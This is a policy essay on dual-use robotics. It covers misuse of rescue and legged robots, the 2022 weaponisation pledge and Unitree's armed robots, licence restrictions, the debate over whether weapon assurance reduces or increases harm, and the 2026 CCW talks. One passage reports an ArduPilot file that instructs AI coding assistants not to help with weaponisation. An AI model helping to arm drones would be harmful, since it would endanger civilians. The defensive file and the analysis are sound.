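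The fail-safe library seems safer to publish in full, because it offers attackers little and rescuers benefit when outsiders check it for mistakes. Its developers should probably worry more about sabotage than about misuse. Righetti and Boulanin cite an attempt to hide a back door in XZ Utils, a program distributed with Linux, and report that most ROS users admit they put too little effort into security. A back door in a popular fail-safe library could bring down any drones that use it, including a rescue service's.

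### Four proposals and a comparison with biology

Righetti and Boulanin make four proposals, one of which is to restrict access to high-risk material. They also want universities to offer courses on responsible research and to cover misuse in core robotics courses, where students design actual systems. They want funders to require risk assessments, and journals and conferences to credit good ones as research. Finally, they want roboticists to agree on red lines, meaning uses that the field won't support. Mainstream conferences and journals would no longer accept work in an "unacceptable" category.

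Teaching and awards take few resources, and a laboratory can start them without waiting for anyone else. Red lines are much harder to agree on; states have been arguing about autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. Righetti and Boulanin also suggest, less prominently, that a professional body keep a record of real cases of misuse, including which technology people used and where. This may be more useful than the other measures because assessors could base their likelihood scores on recorded cases rather than guesses.

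Several of these ideas come from biology. The preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv screen submissions for material that could threaten biosecurity or health, and companies that make synthetic genes commonly check who is ordering them and why. Righetti and Boulanin suggest grading robotics research much as biologists grade laboratories by biosafety level.

Controls on biological research work partly because some of the things they cover are scarce. Research on the most dangerous pathogens needs specialised laboratories, and American laboratories must register before holding certain pathogens and toxins. Robotics has few comparable places to inspect. Someone developing a robot swarm can work in a garage, using motors, cameras and batteries that toy makers also buy.

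Screening publications is difficult even in biology. In 2011, a US advisory board asked two teams that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets to leave important details out of their papers. The board changed its mind in 2012, and both papers appeared. The rules are still changing. In May 2025, a US presidential order paused federal funding for dangerous research of this kind and required officials to replace the oversight policy.

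The reviewers of the flu papers could point to the dangerous mutations, but a reviewer of robotics papers often couldn't point to anything similar. Martina reported for Reuters in August 2026 that the Chinese company Unitree had based its best-selling robot dogs on openly published research funded by the US Army and other military programmes. Ben Katz, then at MIT, described the motor units for a small robot called Mini Cheetah in his master's thesis. Within six months, he found Chinese companies making copies. Katz says the dimensions of Unitree's Go series match Mini Cheetah's "to the millimeter".

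A screener would probably have found nothing to remove from a thesis about motors for a robot that can do backflips. Unitree did nothing underhanded, and none of the American researchers who spoke to Reuters wanted to keep such work secret. Katz thinks cheap motor units have helped the whole field advance, which presumably includes rescue robots.

In a shorter version of their argument for IEEE Spectrum, Righetti and Boulanin say that misuse is probably more likely in robotics than in nuclear or biological research because it takes fewer resources. But a robot can't copy itself and spread as a pathogen can, so robotics is more likely to cause many limited harms than one catastrophe. Tracking buyers and recording misuse would therefore probably help more than searching for papers too dangerous to publish.

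### The 2022 pledge

Boston Dynamics, Unitree, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics signed an open letter in October 2022, which Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) printed in full. They promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that enables them, and not to support anyone else who did. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk of weaponisation. They said they did not object to existing technologies that states use for defence and law enforcement.

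Open Robotics says in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) that it helped write the letter after a year of discussion with colleagues in the industry. It also develops ROS, whose licence lets anyone use it. It could refuse to help an army arm a robot, but it couldn't withdraw ROS from an army that already had it.

The signatories created no inspector or penalty, so each enforces the pledge on its own customers. Boston Dynamics' terms of sale prohibit using its robots as weapons, or to harm or intimidate any person or animal, and its staff discuss intended uses with buyers before and after a sale. It still sells to police forces and armies, for example to inspect suspicious packages or search for survivors. Buyers can later use a robot for a different purpose, as the Dallas police did when they killed someone with a bomb-disposal robot. If a customer used a Boston Dynamics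 robot this way, the company could act on the breach of contract and perhaps refuse further updates.

Unitree's robots have tested the pledge much more severely. In September 2023, less than a year after the letter, US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1. That month, the US Army got a waiver to buy two Go2s because it couldn't find enough satisfactory American robots. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed Unitree's B1 robots in an exercise with Cambodian troops. *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (Sun, 2026) says the robots carried assault rifles. According to the research firm Kharon, a Chinese military video from April 2025 showed a robot with the Go2 logo firing an automatic rifle, and a vocational college in Chongqing demonstrated two armed Unitree dogs that July.

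Unitree said in August 2025 that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all such modifications. Sun thinks this is more or less true and is the real problem. Unitree has grown with the help of tax relief, state support and sales to universities, some of which do military research, so the Chinese military didn't need to give it an order or a contract.

Unitree's sales to universities are the strongest evidence against the company itself. Kharon found that at least eight of its university customers had licences for classified defence research or manufacturing. One of them, North University of China, wrote in procurement documents in December 2022 that its Unitree purchase was for "weapon science and technology", two months after Unitree had promised to review its customers' plans. Kharon's findings don't prove that Unitree knew this, but a careful review would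 probably have raised questions about a university known for ordnance research.

Low prices make such reviews harder. By Kharon's figures, a Boston Dynamics Spot costs $75,000, so talking to each buyer adds relatively little to the cost of a sale. Unitree sells the Go2 for $1,600 and sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025. If each sale took an hour to review, Unitree would need about ten full-time employees, which it could afford at a valuation of about $9 billion. The reviewers still wouldn't know who bought the robots second-hand.

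Some of the other evidence is weaker. In spring 2026, Kharon reported that Unitree had worked with a company called Baweitong on a robot dog for firefighting reconnaissance. A month earlier, Baweitong had signed a cooperation agreement with the maker of the "Robot Wolf", an armed robot that the Chinese army uses in exercises. This connects a rescue product to a weapons maker through a shared partner, but it doesn't show that any Unitree technology is in the Robot Wolf. DW also found that a popular video of Unitree's humanoid robots at a shooting drill was AI-generated.

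The US government has responded with restrictions on Unitree. The Pentagon put the company on its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026 (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military*, 2026). It had published a similar list in February and immediately deleted it without explanation, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). The listing limits the US military's future use of Unitree's technology but isn't a sanction. In July, American regulators also banned imports of future foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots. The ban can protect American buyers and manufacturers, but it doesn't affect whether someone in China arms a robot.

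Humanoid robots may make the pledge harder to keep. Baptista reported for Reuters in September 2026 that Chinese military researchers were testing humanoids against battlefield requirements, although Reuters found no sign that an operational unit had deployed an armed one. The US Army has its own humanoid competition, with offensive missions among the possible uses. Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics both make humanoids, so their own country's army could ask them for robots to use in combat.

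### Should companies decide?

Ghost Robotics applauds the spirit of the pledge but didn't join it. The company objects that the signatories never defined "general purpose" and cites Unitree's armed robots as a reason to doubt the pledge's effect. It argues that in a democracy the elected government, not individual companies, should set policy on armed robots, through rules like the Pentagon's directive and export controls.

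Ghost Robotics has a commercial interest in this view. According to Martina, armed forces and government agencies have bought most of the roughly 1,000 Vision 60 robots it has delivered. The Conversation reports that in 2021 the company showed one with a rifle controlled by a human operator. But the argument still deserves an answer. If a parliament decides that its soldiers need armed robots to defend the country, it isn't obvious why a manufacturer's managers should be able to prevent it.

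A manufacturer that refuses to supply robots for use as weapons doesn't prevent that use, since the army can buy from someone else. Boston Dynamics declines to supply such robots but leaves the government free to arm others, much as a doctor can decline to take part in a lawful execution. The refusal would be more troubling if one company controlled the whole market. Ghost Robotics' principle of relying on governments to decide gives different answers in different countries. It would allow Unitree's robots to carry rifles if Chinese law did. Ghost Robotics limits its argument to democracies but doesn't explain what makers elsewhere should do.

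The two companies both sell to armies, support rescue work and want government rules. They disagree about whether a maker should also refuse uses that the law allows. A maker that refuses them needs a clearer rule than "general purpose". "No weapon on any robot we sell" would be easier to check, and would still let an army use the robots to find its wounded.

### Civil clauses and software licences

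Some universities set limits for their researchers. Dozens of German universities have civil clauses, which commit them to research for civilian or peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen adopted one in 1986. A civil clause protects students from being drawn into weapons research they didn't choose. It can also stop a rescue-robotics group from accepting a contract to arm its robots, though an army could still download the group's code.

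Critics say that civil clauses restrict academic freedom and deny help to democracies that need to defend themselves. Bavaria banned such clauses in 2024. A broad clause could also block work that would protect people, such as testing an army's evacuation robot or measuring how often a weapon fails to recognise a hospital.

A narrower promise can rule out one kind of weapon and still allow other military research. In 2018, more than 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened an AI laboratory with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. They called it off within a week, after KAIST's president promised that the university wouldn't develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. KAIST could still do other military research, including on rescue.

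Software licences could bind users as well as researchers. Righetti and Boulanin suggest licences that prohibit particular uses, which would give developers grounds to refuse updates, revoke access or sue. ArduPilot uses the GPLv3 licence, which lets people run the software for any purpose and generally lets them remove a ban on weapons if an earlier developer added one. A licence that excludes a whole field of use also doesn't meet the most widely accepted definition of open source, so many projects would refuse to include the code.

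Enforcing a licence is the larger problem. Meta's terms for its Llama language models prohibited military use, yet Righetti and Boulanin cite reports that the Chinese military uses them. Meta made an exception for American defence agencies in November 2024. A militia will ignore a ban on "military use". But a fire service's lawyers may advise against software with such a ban if soldiers help with earthquake searches. A ban on mounting weapons would cause rescuers less trouble. It might deter a commercial drone maker, which has assets and a reputation to lose, but probably not a country at war.

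ArduPilot's developers can still refuse to give advice, which matters because an army that modifies an autopilot may need help from people who understand it. AI coding assistants make such help easier to get elsewhere. By February 2026, the developers had added a file alongside the source code that instructs AI assistants never to generate code that supports weaponisation, but anyone who copies the project can delete the file.

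## Does better assurance restrain autonomous weapons or make them easier to field?

ArduPilot's developers refuse to help anyone arm a drone. Suppose an army that already has armed drones asks them instead for a reliable way for operators to call off an attack. This might save civilians who walk into the target area at the last moment, but it might also make the army confident enough to fly armed drones that it would otherwise have left in storage. People who work on autonomous weapons disagree about which effect is larger, and therefore about whether sharing assurance tools with weapons makers does any good.

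### The argument for restraint

Ronald Arkin, who led the work on the ethical governor, is the best-known defender of helping. In notes for the public radio programme The World, he starts from two assumptions: that there will always be wars, and that armies will eventually fight them with autonomous systems. If so, he thinks scientists should look for ways to make those systems spare civilians. The full argument goes something like this:

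1. Armies will field autonomous weapons whether or not researchers help to make them safer.
2. A tested weapon with built-in limits wrongly kills fewer people per attack than an untested one, and perhaps fewer than human soldiers do.
3. Better assurance doesn't lead armies to attack much more often.
4. Withholding assurance tools therefore costs lives.

Arkin argues that autonomous weapons are inevitable and that they would cause fewer deaths per attack. The argument also depends on armies not attacking much more often, an assumption that usually goes unstated.

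There is good evidence that armies will field some autonomous weapons. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. *Seeking the ethical robot* (McNally, 2014) reports that Arkin listed existing systems in a 2014 talk to US Army researchers, including Patriot missiles and the Navy's Aegis cruisers. But Patriot and Aegis mostly shoot at missiles and aircraft, so they don't show that weapons that search for people are equally inevitable, or that armies will use a fixed number of them.

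Arkin's case for fewer deaths per attack rests partly on speed. A weapon a few seconds from its target may detect a school bus too late to "call home", and then only its onboard software can stop the attack. Soldiers also have their own reasons to want testing, since an unreliable weapon can hit their own side. Ukraine's delegation told UN talks in September 2026 that any responsible user of these weapons must care whether they are reliable and predictable. On this point, the interests of soldiers and civilians overlap.

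Arkin would also limit how widely armies use these weapons. He told the Army researchers to look for narrow jobs such as clearing rooms and countering snipers, and he opposed robot armies even if someone could build them. "We need humans in the battlespace to understand how horrible war can be," he said. In his radio notes he wanted the weapons kept away from large concentrations of civilians, and he accepted that public discussion might end in a ban. Like his critics, he worries that war could become too easy.

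### The argument that assurance enables

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey answered Arkin in a 2012 article with the pointed title *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare*. Sharkey objected that words like "ethical" and "humane" make military robots sound more capable than they are and hide the legal problems. He has also warned that leaders will find it easier to go to war when machines take the risks. The strongest version of this side's argument is roughly:

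1. Some armies hold back because they can't show that autonomous weapons are reliable and lawful.
2. Assurance removes that obstacle, makes the weapons respectable, and lowers the political cost of using force.
3. The additional attacks do more wrongful harm than assurance prevents.
4. Better assurance therefore increases total harm, even if each attack is cleaner.

Approval procedures support the claim that better assurance removes obstacles to fielding autonomous weapons. The US defence department wants test evidence before it fields such a weapon, so a contractor who produces good evidence is closer to approval. The procedure is meant to work this way, and passing the tests probably affects how many weapons the department buys.

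The evidence may also be worse than it looks. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, and Sarah Myers West argue that AI developers use the terms of safety engineering but have replaced its established methods with vaguer ones. In their view, this speeds up military adoption and lowers the safety standard that defence systems used to meet. They criticise weak assurance that passes for strong assurance, so someone could accept their whole argument and still want armies to test their weapons properly.

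Campaigners also accept testing. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (March 2026) asked states to negotiate draft measures on testing and legal review into a binding instrument. The campaign objects when an army treats a test as a substitute for legal limits.

### When cleaner attacks do more harm

Both sides can agree that assurance makes each attack less harmful and still disagree about the total. Suppose an army would fly N attack missions without assurance, each causing h wrongful deaths on average. Assurance cuts the deaths per mission by a fraction r and multiplies the number of missions by k. The total goes from N × h to

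kN × (1 − r)h,

so it falls only if k(1 − r) is below 1.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the army would fly 1,000 missions without assurance and wrongly kill 20 people. Testing cuts these deaths per mission by 60%. If the testing makes the army somewhat more confident and it flies 1,500 missions, it wrongly kills 12 people (20 × 1.5 × 0.4), and Arkin's side is right. If the same testing persuades the army to fly 4,000 missions, it wrongly kills 32 people (20 × 4 × 0.4), and Sharkey's side is right.

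The better the assurance, the more growth in use it can offset:

| Cut in wrongful deaths per mission (r) | Growth in missions that cancels the benefit (k) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

Commanders decide how often to use a weapon based on how well they think it works, but the number of people it wrongly kills also depends on how well it actually works in war. Suppose testing suggests that a weapon will cut wrongful deaths per mission by 60%, so the army flies 1,500 missions, but jamming and decoys reduce the real cut to 30%. The army then wrongly kills 21 people, one more than it would have with no testing. Overstating assurance is therefore worse than describing it accurately. This is the best reason to worry about reusing civilian certificates for weapons, since a certificate that doesn't cover jamming can still impress a buyer.

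The formula leaves out what the additional missions replace, which matters a great deal to Arkin, who compares robots with human soldiers. In the example with 4,000 missions, 3,000 are new. If 600 of those replace air strikes by human crews that would have wrongly killed 2 people per 100 strikes, the army avoids 12 deaths, which cancels the increase from 20 to 32. Sharkey's argument therefore holds only if most of the new missions are attacks that nobody would otherwise have carried out.

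Rivals can raise the total number of wrongful deaths. In the example with 1,500 missions, assurance saved 8 people. If a neighbouring country responds by fielding untested weapons of its own, at 2 wrongful deaths per 100 missions, those weapons would wrongfully kill 8 people in only 400 missions, cancelling the gain.

The calculation counts only wrongful deaths, so it leaves out soldiers whom the law allows an army to kill, and more of them would die if k rose. It is also hard to apply to a war that starts only because the expected losses looked small, since there were no earlier missions to multiply. Someone who thinks a machine should never select a person to kill would object whatever the value of r.

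### How little anyone knows about r and k

There seems to be no published measurement of either number for autonomous weapons. The closest evidence on r is the analysis Devitt and colleagues cite, which found that human error caused most of more than 2,000 civilian casualty incidents. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, but it doesn't show how many of those errors a machine would have avoided, or what new ones it would have made. Hardly any results from tests in simulators or with cadets can be converted into deaths per attack.

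Even the starting point for k is unclear. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but have not been widely deployed. If so, a small absolute increase in deployment would produce a large k.

Changes in use are also hard to attribute to better assurance. The rapid growth in Ukraine's ground-robot missions during 2026 probably had much more to do with Russian drones than with any test result. Attack drones could spread just as fast for equally practical reasons. In a note on the event page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) point out that armies carry out assurance and legal reviews during procurement, and that many are now changing procurement to adopt military AI faster.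 If testing and weapons increased together, an observer couldn't tell whether the testing had caused the increase in weapons.

Testing can also make k smaller than 1. When Diller and colleagues ran their ethics benchmark on a simulated drone, they concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. An army that followed that advice would fly fewer missions because of the test. The most useful thing to find out is probably whether armies do follow such advice. Auditors could check this without measuring deaths, by counting how many weapons failed a test and how many of those the army fielded anyway. If almost no weapons fail, assurance is mostly helping armies field them.

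### The talks in Geneva

States have been debating a version of this question at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) met for 30 days over three years and, on 4 September 2026, adopted draft elements for an instrument. The elements are not binding, and the group did not decide what kind of instrument they might go into.

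Supporters of a treaty were disappointed but willing to proceed. By then, more than 70 states had backed the draft as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text understated the group's progress but was good enough to start from.

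The decision on what to do next fell to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November. The positions below come from that week and from a preparatory meeting in September, for which there is a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*:

| State or group | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Negotiations on new rules |
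| South Africa | A clear mandate to negotiate, inside the convention |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, possibly with some non-binding parts |
| France | A "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol |
| China | Further development of rules, under a mandate acceptable to all |
| India | More time for discussion, and no obstacles to peaceful research |
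| UK, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Israel | No binding rules, according to two EU diplomats |
| United States | Five more years of talks, on optional guidelines |
| Russia | No new restrictions, and more discussion |

Russia's delegation used a form of the restraint argument in September, when it said that autonomous weapons have big advantages that can reduce harm and that it saw no convincing reason for additional limits. Arkin starts from a similar hope but wants the weapons "suitably restrained". Russia's version needs stronger evidence than Arkin's because it assumes the benefit without any new rule requiring armies to demonstrate it.

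By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but this wasn't enough to secure one. Løvold (2026), of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text was weakened overnight. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on Saturday, it had become a proposal to negotiate an "instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By 3:30 the prohibitions had gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

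The conference ended at about 4:30 on the morning of 21 November. States agreed that the experts would develop an instrument by consensus and report back in 2028, but left the instrument's legal force undecided. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement while acknowledging its shortcomings. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted the outcome. Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue one elsewhere.

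The ICRC also wants more than the draft offers. In a working paper for the experts' last session, it recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to military objectives "by nature" (ICRC, 2026). A tank is military by nature, whereas a school becomes a military objective only if soldiers use it for military purposes. These limits would exclude the targets for which better assurance is hardest to produce, so nobody would have to show that a weapon can recognise a surrendering soldier before it fires at people.

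### Testing and civilian technology in the drafts

The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) says that states should make sure they understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, partly by "conducting testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations". It says they should also review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon selects targets.

A transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegations were still arguing over the testing clause in the final week. The word "realistic" was no longer in the text, and Australia asked to restore it. Ukraine and Mexico agreed that simulations should reproduce the conditions of actual combat. The UK wanted simulations only "when necessary", since other methods may sometimes establish how a weapon will perform. That is reasonable for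 a simple weapon, but it also lets each army decide whether its weapon is simple enough to go without simulations.

Several states also wanted weapons to be "adequately" or "sufficiently" predictable, without saying how predictable that is. NIST similarly lets the buyer of a robot set the pass marks. This works for NIST because a fire chief who sets a mark too low suffers the consequences, but when a weapon's mark is too low, most of the consequences fall on people who had no say in setting it.

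After the report's adoption, France listed the technical characteristics of tests and legal reviews of modified weapons among the subjects that still needed work. The reviews could matter as much as the tests, because changing one line of code can reverse a robot's behaviour. The December wording would have covered such a change because it depended on the effect on targeting rather than the amount of code.

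The December draft would stop states from transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully, but it doesn't mention civilian technology, including the software, sensors and test methods that go into those weapons. When states raised the subject in September, they usually wanted to protect their industries. India asked that any future framework leave peaceful uses alone. In a session that the United Nations transcribed on 4 September, Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research or require anyone to share source code or training data. An outside expert would need some of that code or data to check a manufacturer's claims.

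The definition can cover civilian robots. Before the group adopted its report, the chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected wording about the purpose a system was designed for. The December version also requires the system to include a weapon, so an unarmed search drone falls outside it. The same drone would meet the definition if someone added an explosive charge and let the software choose whom to attack.

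### Four policies for assurance tools

**Sharing everything** is close to what happens now. NIST's procedures and the Bristol proofs are already public, so withdrawing them would mostly inconvenience rescuers. Publishing them also seems unlikely to raise k much for a large army. A rich army could develop for itself the tools that carry over best from rescue to weapons, such as reliability arithmetic and model checking. It would have the most trouble developing evidence about lawful targets, and rescue robotics has none to share. A militia gains more, particularly from tested code with a good manual. But open methods also let outsiders check whether a weapon is as safe as its maker claims, which helps keep a commander's confidence in line with the real value of r. Anyone who publishes a tool or a certificate can help by stating plainly which uses the evidence doesn't cover.

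A more cautious laboratory might share only the tools that stop or limit a robot, such as abort commands, virtual fences and software that recognises a red cross. The reversal experiments give this some support, since a module that can only block actions is harder to misuse than one that chooses the best action. Recognition software is an exception, because an attacker could use it to find targets.

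A tool that restrains a weapon can still increase its use. Good brakes let people drive faster, and a commander who can call off an attack may order more attacks. If a reliable abort command halved wrongful deaths per mission but tripled the number of missions, total wrongful deaths would rise by half. The command may also be less effective in war than in rescue, because an enemy can jam it. So the policy lowers the risk of direct misuse but doesn't settle the dispute between Arkin and Sharkey.

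**Conditions on use** could address k directly. The December draft would have states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself, and a supplier could ask for the same limits in a contract. Such conditions would restrain an army at war more if they were attached to expert help than to code that anyone can download, where they are nearly useless. The army needs skilled people to produce new evidence about a weapon's detector, its behaviour under jamming and its supervisors. An engineer could agree to test an army's drone only if the army lets independent reviewers see the failures and promises not to field a version that fails. Large armies can hire someone less demanding, so this would mainly influence smaller armies and companies with a reputation to protect.

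The remaining option, which fits the results on transfer best, is to regulate the weapon but not the tools. A fire service and an army can use the same drone, test or fail-safe software. The difference lies in the target, the mission and the people in charge, which a rule about weapons can address but a rule about tools can't. This option also spares rescuers the kind of obstacles that export controls already create for them.

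Such rules would depend on assurance. The December draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", and someone has to test the weapon to find out. The same test will clear some weapons for use, which is what Sharkey's side fears, but a legal limit on targets and numbers would then hold k down, which a test alone doesn't do. That makes regulation with compulsory testing more attractive than just sharing or just withholding tools. But the rules don't exist internationally, and they can't come out of the Geneva process before 2028 without the agreement of Russia and the United States. Until then, governments that want these limits will have to impose them on their own armies and budgets.
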